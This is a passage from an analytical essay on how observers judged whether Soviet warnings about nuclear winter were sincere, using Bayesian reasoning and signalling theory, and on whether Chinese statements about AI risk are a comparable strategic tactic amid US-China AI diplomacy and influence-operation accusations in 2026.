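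By the 1970s the Soviet leader could safely say such things, at least to foreign audiences. In July 1974 Brezhnev said in Poland that the world's weapons could destroy every living thing several times over. That February, a Soviet admiral had written in the armed forces' newspaper that communists rejected such talk and "harbor no sentiments of hopelessness or pessimism".

The two messages still conflicted ten years later. In July 1984 a military journal published a directive for civil defence instructors, which acknowledged that Soviet scientists were telling the world how destructive a nuclear war would be, but warned that this knowledge "must not morally disarm our people before the aggressor". The double message is weak evidence of either cynicism or fear, because a cynical government would want its citizens to stay calm while foreigners panicked, and so would a frightened government that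 expected to need its citizens in a war.

### Did nuclear winter move Gorbachev?

A message can also change the people who deliver it. In Helsinki in 1983, Moiseyev argued that nuclear winter, however frightening, strengthened the case for deterrence. His listeners wanted complete disarmament and disliked this argument. He later used the same findings to argue for complete disarmament himself, though it is unclear whether he had changed his mind or only what he said.

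Gorbachev later said that nuclear winter had partly influenced his policy. In an interview with Salon (2000), he said that Russian and American models had shown how destructive it would be, and that this knowledge was "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". The interviewer had asked him about nuclear weapons and the environment together, which may have prompted him to mention nuclear winter. In *If you don’t get rid of nuclear weapons, then sooner or later*, Mohr and Schepp (2015) asked whether he had meant his call in March 1985 for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons. He replied that the discussion about disarmament had already gone on "far too long". That answer suggests impatience with diplomats rather than fear of nuclear winter, though he could have had both motives.

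Robock and colleagues rely heavily on the interview from 2000. They write that nuclear winter theory helped to end the arms race and that both Gorbachev and Reagan accepted the results. They quote what Reagan said in 1985, while he was in office, but for Gorbachev they cite only his recollection, and no letter, briefing or Politburo minute from 1985 to 1987. They also argue that the Soviet collapse cannot have ended the arms race, because it came afterwards. The collapse did come afterwards, but the shortage of money began well before it. Two of the six, Alan Robock and Brian Toon, had worked on the theory in the 1980s, and the paper expresses pride in having had a role in the outcome. KAUST repeats the claim about the two leaders without adding evidence.

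Rindzevičiūtė has better evidence from the time. In September 1984, Issues of Philosophy, a journal that reflected the Academy's priorities, published an article on the possible extinction of humanity by Moiseyev and Ivan Frolov, a leading party philosopher. The party then included "global problems", including the nuclear threat, in its programme for the first time. In 1986 Vadim Zagladin, another party philosopher, wrote that the draft programme reflected the conclusions of scientists who had studied the consequences of nuclear war. He quoted its warning of a war without victors in which "the whole world civilization can perish". The party had adopted almost the same sentence that its journal had earlier attacked Malenkov for using.

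This shows that the warning had reached the people who wrote party doctrine by the time Gorbachev was in power, but not that nuclear winter persuaded them. Zagladin thanked scientists who had studied nuclear war in general, possibly including Chazov's doctors. Brezhnev had said much the same years before anyone calculated the effects of the smoke. The research most likely gave new authority to an idea that Soviet leaders already found acceptable.

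Sources disagree about how widely the idea spread within the Soviet Union. Tarko complains that the Soviet public learned almost nothing about nuclear winter, apart from brief newspaper items, a few scientific articles and two scholarly books. Rindzevičiūtė found articles in two Soviet science magazines as early as December 1983, and a large number of popular and specialist books from the middle of the decade. Tarko is clearly exaggerating, but whatever the public knew, Gorbachev could have heard about nuclear winter from his adviser Velikhov. He very probably knew of the theory, and it may well have strengthened a wish for disarmament that he had for other reasons. Minutes showing that he told the Politburo to cut missiles because of nuclear winter would be much stronger evidence than an interview he gave after leaving office.

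### Scientists without power

Up to 1985, a sceptic could have accepted that Moiseyev was frightened and still made a good case that it made no difference, because he did not control any missiles. The computing centre listed nuclear winter as its main achievement of 1983–84, but its environmental modellers received much less money than colleagues who modelled oil and gas extraction. In March 1984 the president of the Academy told its members that a nuclear war might make the world uninhabitable, and then asked them to develop better defence technology.

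Rindzevičiūtė quotes Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied how scientists influenced arms control, as calling nuclear winter a "fleeting episode". But he did not think scientists were powerless. His work concentrates on the Pugwash conferences, and Rindzevičiūtė acknowledges that historians have documented the conferences' influence on Gorbachev's arms cuts well. Evangelista judged that the nuclear winter argument did not achieve much, but the same circle of scientists could still have achieved a good deal by other means.

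Rindzevičiūtė thinks historians who look only for treaties miss most of the research's effect. Moiseyev used the research to argue that governments could not simply command nature and would have to guide human activity within the limits of the biosphere. Officials outside the peace campaign took notice, and the staff of a tractor institute, for example, had a modeller brief them for their long-term planning. Moiseyev also recalled a military strategist telling him that the modellers had "foolishly" made his work obsolete.

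These examples show that the idea spread, but not that it reduced the number of weapons. The people planning tractors did not decide how many missiles to build, and the strategist's remark comes from Moiseyev's own memoir. Rindzevičiūtė is persuasive about the history of Soviet thought, but Evangelista's narrower test was more useful to a foreign government that wanted to know whether Soviet fear would lead to arms cuts.

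The sceptic also assumes that the scientists will stay as weak as they are. Von Hippel doubted in the 1980s that nuclear winter had much effect on defence policy, but Rindzevičiūtė reports that he has since credited the Soviet scientists involved with a strong influence on Gorbachev's decision to make deep cuts. He worked closely with some of them and may overstate their influence. Velikhov's part in opening the Soviet test site to American seismologists is better documented. Von Hippel and Kurokawa describe Gorbachev's advisers as pursuing disarmament as part of a larger effort to reform the Soviet Union and bring it into the world economy, so by then they had more to offer him than a warning. An American official could have correctly dismissed these men in early 1984 as unable to change policy, but that judgement would have held for only about a year.

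## How can an observer tell sincere fear from strategic fear?

An observer should compare how likely a speech or act would be if the fear were real with how likely it would be if the speaker only wanted an advantage. If both kinds of speaker would probably do the same thing, the observer learns almost nothing from it. By this test, much of what Washington watched most closely in the 1980s, including Soviet speeches and missile counts, was poor evidence about Soviet fear.

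### The rule and an example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if sincere) / P(evidence if strategic)

The prior odds are the observer's odds that the fear is sincere before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. P(evidence if sincere) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the people who decide on weapons believe their own warning. P(evidence if strategic) is the probability of seeing it if they don't believe the warning and are only using it.

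In an invented example, an observer starts out 30 per cent sure that a rival's fear is sincere. The rival's leader then gives a moving speech about the end of civilisation. A sincere leader and a strategic one would be equally likely to give it, so the observer should stay at 30 per cent.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's fear is sincere, and the rival then scraps weapons it could have kept. If a sincere state would do this with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.1, the odds of sincerity rise sixfold to 2.57, a probability of 72 per cent. If the rival instead refuses inspection, which a sincere state would do with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.9, the odds fall by a third and the probability of sincerity drops to 22 per cent. Refusal lowers it so little because sincere states also refuse when they are weak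 and want to hide it, as Khrushchev did.

An observer who is 72 per cent confident that a rival's fear is sincere has enough confidence to trust it if wrongly trusting and wrongly doubting would do equal harm, because the threshold is then 50 per cent. The threshold rises to 90 per cent if trusting a liar would do nine times as much harm as doubting a sincere rival. A second act of the same kind would raise the observer's confidence to 94 per cent, provided the two acts had separate causes.

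### Where the probabilities come from

The two probabilities have to come from outside the formula. Political scientists and economists have tried to work out which words and acts someone faking fear would avoid.

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a state can send signals with little effort, while indices are too hard to fake or too much a part of the state's character. Brezhnev's speeches were signals, while RYaN, the KGB's secret watch for a nuclear attack, was closer to an index.

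Words alone can still carry some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who knows something the listener does not and wants a somewhat different response from the one the listener would choose. They showed that such a speaker can convey only a rough range within which the truth lies, and that the message becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences move closer together.

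Suppose a danger lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and the listener thinks every level equally likely. The speaker wants the listener to prepare for a danger 10 points higher than the true one, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the reaction it wants. If the speaker named exact figures, he would always exaggerate, and the listener would know it. He can credibly convey only whether the danger is below or above 30. The listener prepares for 15 on hearing "low" and for 65 on hearing "high". When the danger is exactly 30, the speaker wants the listener to prepare for 40, which is midway between 15 and 65, so he gains nothing by lying when the danger is above or below 30. If he wanted to add 25 points or more, he could credibly convey nothing.

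According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything if he and his listener want exactly the same thing, but his words amount to "babbling" if their interests are wholly opposed. The superpowers were between these extremes, since both wanted to avoid nuclear war but they wanted opposite things for SDI. An American could therefore give some credit to a Soviet physicist's warning that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but much less to his conclusion that Washington should stop its programme first. However, in the notes' model the listener knows how far the speaker wants to exaggerate, and Washington did not know this about Moscow.

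Words may also be informative if speaking is risky. Robert Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) that a threat can damage relations on matters beyond the one in dispute. A state that cares little about the issue has reason to avoid that risk, so even a purely verbal threat can show resolve. Trager was writing about threats, however. Professing fear seldom carries this risk abroad, though it can be risky at home, as it was for Malenkov.

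Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs up front, for example by mobilising troops, or tie his hands by making a commitment that his public will punish him for breaking. Fearon had mainly threats in mind, but a government that wants to reassure a rival has similar choices. It sinks costs when it destroys missiles it has already paid for, and it ties its hands when it signs a treaty under which inspectors would expose cheating. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do, and called this a puzzle.

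Andrew Kydd applied the idea of costly signals to reassurance in an article (Kydd 2000) and then in the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He concluded that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

Suppose a state is considering cutting its tanks before its rival does. It loses 10 points if the rival exploits the cut. A state that really wants a safer relationship gains 10 if the rival makes cuts of its own, so it should go ahead if it thinks the chance of that is above 50 per cent. A state that cares little about mutual restraint gains only 2, so it needs a chance above 83 per cent. If both put the chance at 60 per cent, only the first will cut its tanks, so the cut is evidence that a state wants a safer relationship. Kydd used Gorbachev as his main example of a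 leader who reassured a rival in this way.

The size of a gesture is therefore a poor guide. Khrushchev's troop cuts were huge, but they also promised to save him money.

### What leaders and analysts look at

Governments do not necessarily pay attention to the most informative evidence. Political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examine how governments judge an adversary's intentions. She compared British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War with the Carter administration's assessments of the Soviet Union and those made during Reagan's second term. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials.

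Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. The first was that they look at its military strength, and the second was that they look at costly behaviour such as invasions, withdrawals and arms treaties. Her own explanation, which she called selective attention, was that leaders rely on their existing theories and on vivid information, especially impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons. For each case she checked whether opinions changed when the evidence did, and then whether officials cited that evidence as their reason. She found strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two explanations.

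The Carter case shows how the method works. In early 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces were helping Ethiopia against Somalia. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, concluded that Moscow had a "larger design". Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought it was only exploiting opportunities. In February Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet military strength. Carter sided with Vance until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, then changed his mind sharply. He had met Brezhnev in Vienna that June and thought they understood each other. He took Brezhnev's explanation of the invasion as an insult to his intelligence. Vance still thought the main Soviet motive was defensive.

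The intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions, but they based their arguments on Soviet weapons. Agencies that thought Moscow was confident in its military power expected an aggressive foreign policy, while those that thought Soviet forces were weaker expected a more moderate one.

Yarhi-Milo is convincing about the difference between the politicians and the agencies. It is harder to tell how much hurt feelings changed Carter's mind, because the invasion was also a large commitment of Soviet resources, and Carter publicly called it a radical departure from earlier Soviet policy. Vance's steadiness doesn't prove that he was ignoring evidence either. He had no reason to change his mind if he thought a frightened Soviet Union and an expansionist one were about equally likely to invade a neighbour with a failing communist government.

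Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not assess whether the observers were right. But both habits are risky for judging fear. An analyst who counts warheads sees much the same growth whether the other side is frightened or ambitious, and a leader who relies on a meeting may be dealing with someone who is good at faking fear.

### The CIA's indicators

In December 1984 the CIA and its partner agencies assessed the Soviet approach to nuclear winter and listed developments that might show that Soviet leaders had begun to take the hypothesis seriously. The table below adds three columns of invented numbers to five of these developments. The last column shows the probability of sincere fear that an observer who started at 30 per cent would reach after seeing each one.

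| Development | Did it happen? | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger civil-defence food stocks | No clear public evidence | 0.3 | 0.2 | 39% |
| Larger role for the state weather service | Partly, by August 1984 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Smaller, more accurate warheads | Already a trend in 1984 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Secret research by weapons institutes | None known in 1984 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% |
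| Approval of large fire experiments | Smoke measurements by 1988 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 63% |

The agencies thought that fear of nuclear winter might force civil-defence officials to plan for about a year of survival instead of about 30 days. A large increase in food stocks "might be an early indicator" that the idea was influencing senior officials. Food is expensive, so stockpiling it could be evidence of sincere fear. But a civil-defence study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also called *Nuclear winter*, reported that both superpowers already had at least a year's food in reserve and that the hard part would be distributing it after a war. New trucks and local depots might therefore have been a better sign of sincere fear than more grain.

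Moscow had other reasons to store food. A 1978 CIA study, summarised in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, listed several motives for Soviet civil defence, including maintaining the supplies needed to keep fighting and convincing enemies that they could not win. During the war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board noted an "unprecedented emphasis on civil defense exercises", which it connected with fear of an American strike. Larger stocks would have been some evidence that Soviet leaders feared a war, but weak evidence that they feared its effect on the climate. A study for the Defense Nuclear Agency found that Soviet sources also insisted that civil defence was just as useful despite the dire predictions. A government that repeated this line could have enlarged its stocks without believing the predictions.

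If the stocks did not grow, that would not show much either. In 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times, consultants told the Pentagon that keeping survivors alive through a nuclear winter could require "far larger supplies of food, fuel and fresh water", but the government did not change its civil-defence plans. A Soviet analyst who applied the CIA's test to Washington would have concluded that nobody there was worried, even though Reagan was talking about Tambora in public.

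The weather service, usually called Hydromet, was the natural place for climate research, but mathematicians at the Academy's computing centre were doing most of it. The CIA called greater Hydromet involvement "an important indicator", though the released text breaks off before the explanation of what it would indicate. Presumably a government that wanted the right answer would turn to its climate experts. But Yuri Izrael, Hydromet's director, and three colleagues had already argued, in a paper presented in Sicily in August 1984, that ozone and nitrogen oxides from the explosions would cool the ground for longer than smoke or dust. The analysts attributed such papers to competition for money, prestige and election to the Academy, and expected more such competition. They were probably right, but their explanation undermines the indicator, because ambitious scientists would have got involved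 whether or not the Politburo was afraid. No public evidence seems to settle whether Hydromet's role grew much afterwards.

Smaller and more accurate warheads would start fewer fires, but the trend towards them began before the theory of nuclear winter, and planners wanted them for other reasons. Secret research would have been better evidence of sincere fear, since it has no propaganda value. But the analysts expected Soviet planners to be curious anyway, so a secret study might have shown only ordinary caution. The analysts had found no such study, which is weak evidence that none existed.

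Soviet approval of large fire experiments was probably the best of these tests. The analysts expected Soviet leaders to refuse unless they became more seriously concerned, because the results might show that earlier Soviet claims were exaggerated. Someone who is afraid would want to run the experiments anyway, to learn how bad the danger is. Approval would have been less revealing if Americans had taken part, since Moscow might have agreed in order to see their measuring equipment.

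By 1988 Soviet scientists were publishing measurements of smoke, which comes closest to the indicator of sincere fear. Publishing them in 1984 would have been stronger evidence, because by 1988 the predictions from American models had already become milder and Moscow had less of a campaign left to protect.

### Where the rule can mislead

A state can make real sacrifices to appear afraid when it isn't. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) points out that mobilising an army costs money whether or not war follows, but also improves the chance of winning one, so a state may mobilise even when it is bluffing. Reassuring acts can have side benefits too, as when a government stops nuclear tests just after finishing the ones it needed. In the invented example, if a strategic state would scrap its weapons with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, seeing it do so raises the observer's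 belief that its fear is sincere to only 39 per cent instead of 72. The danger is greater when a rival knows which acts the observer is counting, because it can choose those that require the least sacrifice. The CIA kept its list of such acts secret until 2010.

Strong initial doubt can also slow an observer's learning. An act that raises one observer's confidence in the rival's sincerity from 30 to 72 per cent will raise another's from 2 to just 11 per cent. Yarhi-Milo argues that some decision-makers do not learn at all. Hawks may dismiss every reassuring act as a trick or a response to economic trouble.

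Hawks who dismiss a rival's actions as a trick may be right in a particular case, so it would be unfair to treat them all as irrational. A government can guard against habitual dismissal by asking its officials to write down, before the rival acts, how likely a sincerely fearful state and a pretender would each be to take a given action. Officials who predicted that no pretender would accept inspectors then have to explain themselves if they later call the rival's acceptance a trick.

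The most serious limit on telling sincere fear from strategic fear is that a state may believe its warning and exploit it at once. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival's leaders are afraid and would rarely run a propaganda campaign, a 20 per cent chance that they are afraid and glad to exploit it, and a 70 per cent chance that they are only pretending. Leaders of the first kind would run a campaign with probability 0.2, and the others with probability 0.9. If the observer then discovers a campaign, the chance that the leaders are afraid falls from 30 per cent to about 24 per cent. An observer who assumed that all frightened leaders behave like the first kind would mistake evidence of exploitation for evidence of insincerity and cut the chance to 9 per cent.

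Some people within a state may also be afraid while others are not, so the observer has to ask who was responsible for an act. Velikhov could sign an agreement with American seismologists largely on his own initiative, so the agreement was better evidence of his views than of the General Staff's. A halt to nuclear tests, however, needed the leader's consent and the army's obedience. The 30 per cent should therefore refer to specific people with specific powers, and the observer has to estimate it again when those people lose office, as Soviet leaders did three times between November 1982 and March 1985.

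## Is China's talk of AI danger read as another peace offensive?

Some American officials and analysts read Chinese warnings about AI as a tactic, but they more often accuse American campaigners of serving Beijing. OpenAI has documented covert Chinese campaigns against American data centres and trade policy. The operators complained about electricity bills and tariffs, not AI escaping human control, and seem to have reached few real people. Chinese leaders have spoken of AI's dangers far more mildly than Soviet leaders spoke of nuclear war.

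### What Chinese leaders have said

In October 2023 President Xi Jinping of China announced a set of principles for governing AI at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of building projects abroad. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and that its governance "bears on the future of humanity". Within a week, China's ambassador to the United Nations forwarded the principles to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

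The Chinese government used the same document to defend its own interests. It claimed "equal rights" for every country to develop AI and opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as quoted in IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). That wording fits American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, though the clause doesn't name them. China would have wanted the chips whether or not it feared AI, so the clause is poor evidence of whether it did.

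On 25 April 2025 Xi addressed China's top leaders at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. According to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities. He called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, pointed out in its translation *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) that Xi also stressed achieving superiority in AI and improving Chinese chips and software.

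In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi came closest to warning that humans could lose control of AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that he told President Donald Trump their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

In these statements Xi named risks in general terms, and in the same speeches he asked for more AI. Malenkov and Brezhnev had both explicitly described a catastrophe, which Xi never did.

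In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public meeting in the US Capitol with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and American scientists including Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), published by Xue's Institute for AI International Governance, described the meeting as a joint warning. Xue called the idea of an AI race between China and the United States an "inaccurate narrative", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). He acknowledged a real rivalry but wanted "safe zones" in which the two countries could co-operate on safety.

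### Suspicion in Washington

Before the meeting began, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, criticised Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and said "the real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard, Responsible Statecraft reported. The investor Marc Andreessen also objected. Sanders replied, in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together. A Washington Post editorial called his ideas a dangerous "cooperation fantasy", according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on China.

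The Bitcoin Policy Institute made the fullest accusation three weeks later in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute, an advocacy group that wants the United States to lead in computing, called the Capitol meeting the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. It pointed out that Xue advises China's State Council and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and that Chinese state media had featured both him and Zeng for years. It regarded both as officials who had come to advise the United States on slowing down.

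The institute was right that neither man was simply an independent academic. But its evidence is mostly published articles, tax filings and grant lists. These can show what state media printed and who gave money to whom, but not that Beijing arranged the invitation. The institute also wrongly dated an interview in which Xue criticised American chip controls to less than three months before the meeting, when it took place fourteen months before.

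Xue's rank might even be a reason to listen to him. Velikhov also held official posts, and he later advised Gorbachev. Nobody outside Beijing can say whether Xue has similar access to China's leaders, but a scientist with no official connections would be much less likely to have it.

Other accusers have targeted Americans, and *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) gives several examples. Trump said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the argument over data centres "a documented psyop". David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, took the absence of similar "doomer" groups in China as a sign that the American campaign to pause AI was manufactured.

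Sacks's argument fails because the Chinese government restricts independent political groups of all kinds, so China would probably have no pause movement even if all its leaders were very worried about AI. For the same reason, the arrest of the Moscow Trust Group did not show that the Politburo was unafraid of nuclear war.

None of these men invokes a Soviet precedent in the remarks Siegel quotes. Siegel herself invokes one against the accusers, recalling that Reagan made charges against the nuclear freeze movement that the House Intelligence Committee's inquiry did not support. An analyst in the Chinese newspaper China Daily also used the Cold War to make a case for co-operation, arguing that Washington and Moscow had worked together on nuclear risks while competing fiercely, and that AI required the same.

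### Three possible motives

China might want to frighten Americans into slowing AI development while its own companies catch up. This would be the closest parallel to a Soviet peace offensive, and Chinese interests make it plausible. But Beijing passed up an excellent opportunity to try it in September 2026. When Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower development, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and state media denounced what they called a plot to hold China back. Soviet newspapers had welcomed comparable Western appeals, printing the names of West German generals and pastors who supported them.

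Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is using alarm about AI to slow America. If a government with such a plan would have a 20 per cent chance of attacking Amodei's proposal, and a government without one would have a 60 per cent chance, the attack lowers the probability of the plan to 25 per cent. The true chances of an attack in the two cases may be closer together, because Amodei wanted international limits that could also bind China. According to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, he also described China as an authoritarian country that might misuse AI, so Beijing could have disliked him even if it liked the alarm he was raising.

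There is better evidence that China uses AI governance to court developing countries. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also reports that he later offered the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, a shared cloud platform and a community for open-source AI. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the Shanghai conference, according to Asia Times (2026).

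This is a campaign for influence, but it relies little on fear. Xi was offering poorer countries cheap, open AI, and warning them that it might escape human control would have made the offer less attractive. The Soviet appeals, by contrast, won foreign support by describing the horror of nuclear weapons.

The third motive is to loosen American export controls on chips, as the 2023 principles and Xue's interview both suggest. If China has been talking about AI risk for this purpose, it has not worked so far. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. He could decide this without judging whether Xi was afraid of AI, because a frightened China could still use the chips to build weapons.

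### Reasons to take the concern seriously

The best evidence that Chinese leaders have some real concern is what they tell one another and their own citizens. In Politburo remarks that Xinhua published in Chinese, Xi asked officials for new laws, monitoring and emergency plans. Soviet officials told foreigners one thing about nuclear war and civil defence instructors another, but Xi's language on AI is much the same at home and abroad.

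However, the language is too vague to show what worries him. "Controllable" could mean that AI obeys its operators, or that it writes only what the party wants people to read. An early-warning system could warn of fraud, unemployment or political dissent as well as a rogue AI. The remarks are good evidence that the leadership thinks AI needs supervision, but they do little to show that it fears for the human race.

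Researchers who follow Chinese policy also doubt that Beijing sees AI the way Silicon Valley does. In a Stanford discussion of the Politburo session, DigiChina's *Forum*, one contributor writes that since ChatGPT appeared, the Chinese government has concentrated on spreading AI through the economy and widening access to computing power and data. The contributor adds that it has not put its key resources behind a few chosen companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work).

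That policy is consistent with sincere caution, but a country that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals would also lose less than the United States from limits on the most powerful systems. Chinese support for such limits would therefore be weaker evidence of sincere caution than American support, unless Chinese companies were by then close to building the systems themselves.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, has a simpler explanation for much of the suspicion. In Siegel's account, he says each government knows its own country is full of conflicting opinions but sees a conspiracy when it looks at the other. This describes well how Americans treated Xue and how Chinese state media treated Amodei. It should make readers wary of any theory that every Chinese official, scientist and newspaper is following one plan, though it does not settle whether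 either man was sincere.

Some Chinese scholars argue for co-operation that would not depend on sincerity. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua, calls for practical measures alongside competition. Xiao found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI while accidents involving advanced systems became more common.

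### Fake accounts and real complaints

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the best-documented Chinese influence operations on AI. OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it judged were probably from China.

The first group posed as ordinary Americans and wrote comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices, often with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group drew cartoons of Trump and criticised American tariffs. Its prompts suggested a connection with China's police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. OpenAI linked them to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

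OpenAI has a stake in the matter, since it was one of the targets and wants to build data centres. But it could see the operators' prompts, and it played down their success. It put the campaign in the lowest category of a scale for measuring influence operations, because most posts attracted little or no attention and none of the activity spread beyond one platform.

Ladislav Bittman had used the same method against the West. Electricity bills were a good subject because Americans were already angry about them. A foreign operator could have tried to spread fear of AI catastrophe in the same way, but neither group did.

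Sam Lyman, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's head of research, told Congress on 15 September 2026 that X had disclosed about 200,000 suspected fake accounts from China, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout*. He said about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had opposed American data centres. Those accounts also wrote about electricity prices, power grids and the environment. Lyman cautioned that "two things can be true at once", because Americans had genuine concerns about data centres too.

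Chinese state media have made similar complaints openly. The Bitcoin Policy Institute found that they warned Americans about the cost of data centres while Beijing paid up to half the energy bills of Chinese ones. This double standard suggests that Beijing would be pleased to see American construction slow down. But the complaints are about the price of electricity, so they aren't evidence of whether Chinese leaders fear AI.

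The institute's evidence about funding is weaker. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, has financed left-wing American groups that often agree with Beijing and oppose American AI companies. Journalists have documented the funding and the groups' links with Chinese state media. The claim that Beijing directs the groups' work on AI is an inference, and Singham denies working at the direction of the Chinese Communist Party. The institute also counts Swiss and British donors as part of the foreign campaign, although most of their grants went to environmental and progressive causes with no evident connection to Chinese policy.

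Politicians have nevertheless repeated the charge. In June 2026 Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, told The Washington Times (2026) that bodies backed by the Chinese Communist Party "may be attempting to influence" decisions on data centres. A week later Senator Tom Cotton cited published reports in calling for a federal investigation. The Washington Times (2026) summarised findings that match the Bitcoin Policy Institute's almost word for word. Cotton may have seen secret evidence as an intelligence committee chairman. But the public accusations rest heavily on a few advocacy reports, so an observer should not treat each politician who repeats them as an independent source.

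In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026), Andy Masley, who writes about AI and the environment, looked for signs that the Chinese efforts had made a difference. In polls, American voters were evenly divided in August 2025 on having a data centre built near them, and by the following May 71 per cent were opposed. Masley thinks the fake accounts were too ineffective to have caused much of this shift, though he acknowledges that some of Singham's groups helped to block data centres in one or two places. His conclusion fits OpenAI's findings, and local anger over bills and land is enough to explain most of the change.

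An American campaign has also tried to spread fear, in this case of China. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. The client was Build American AI, a non-profit linked to a political fund that technology investors finance. People's Daily, the Chinese party newspaper, used the story to its advantage in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026).

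### The dialogue and the incident channel

In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing, where he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), discussed developing the technology and improving its governance but did not mention danger.

China may have wanted talks for reasons that had little to do with AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side in earlier talks seemed to regard AI as one more subject that could help stabilise relations, as climate change had been. The American side sent national security officials to discuss risks. If China still sees the talks this way, its willingness to meet is weak evidence that it fears AI.

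On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting "SI incidents". The next day, the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which otherwise differ little. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but that the Chinese statement did not use it.

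The dispute over the name probably matters little, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for any kind of AI. The agreement to talk and to warn each other matters more, but both governments could easily keep it while building AI as fast as they can. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said this might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He thought China was close enough behind the US to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

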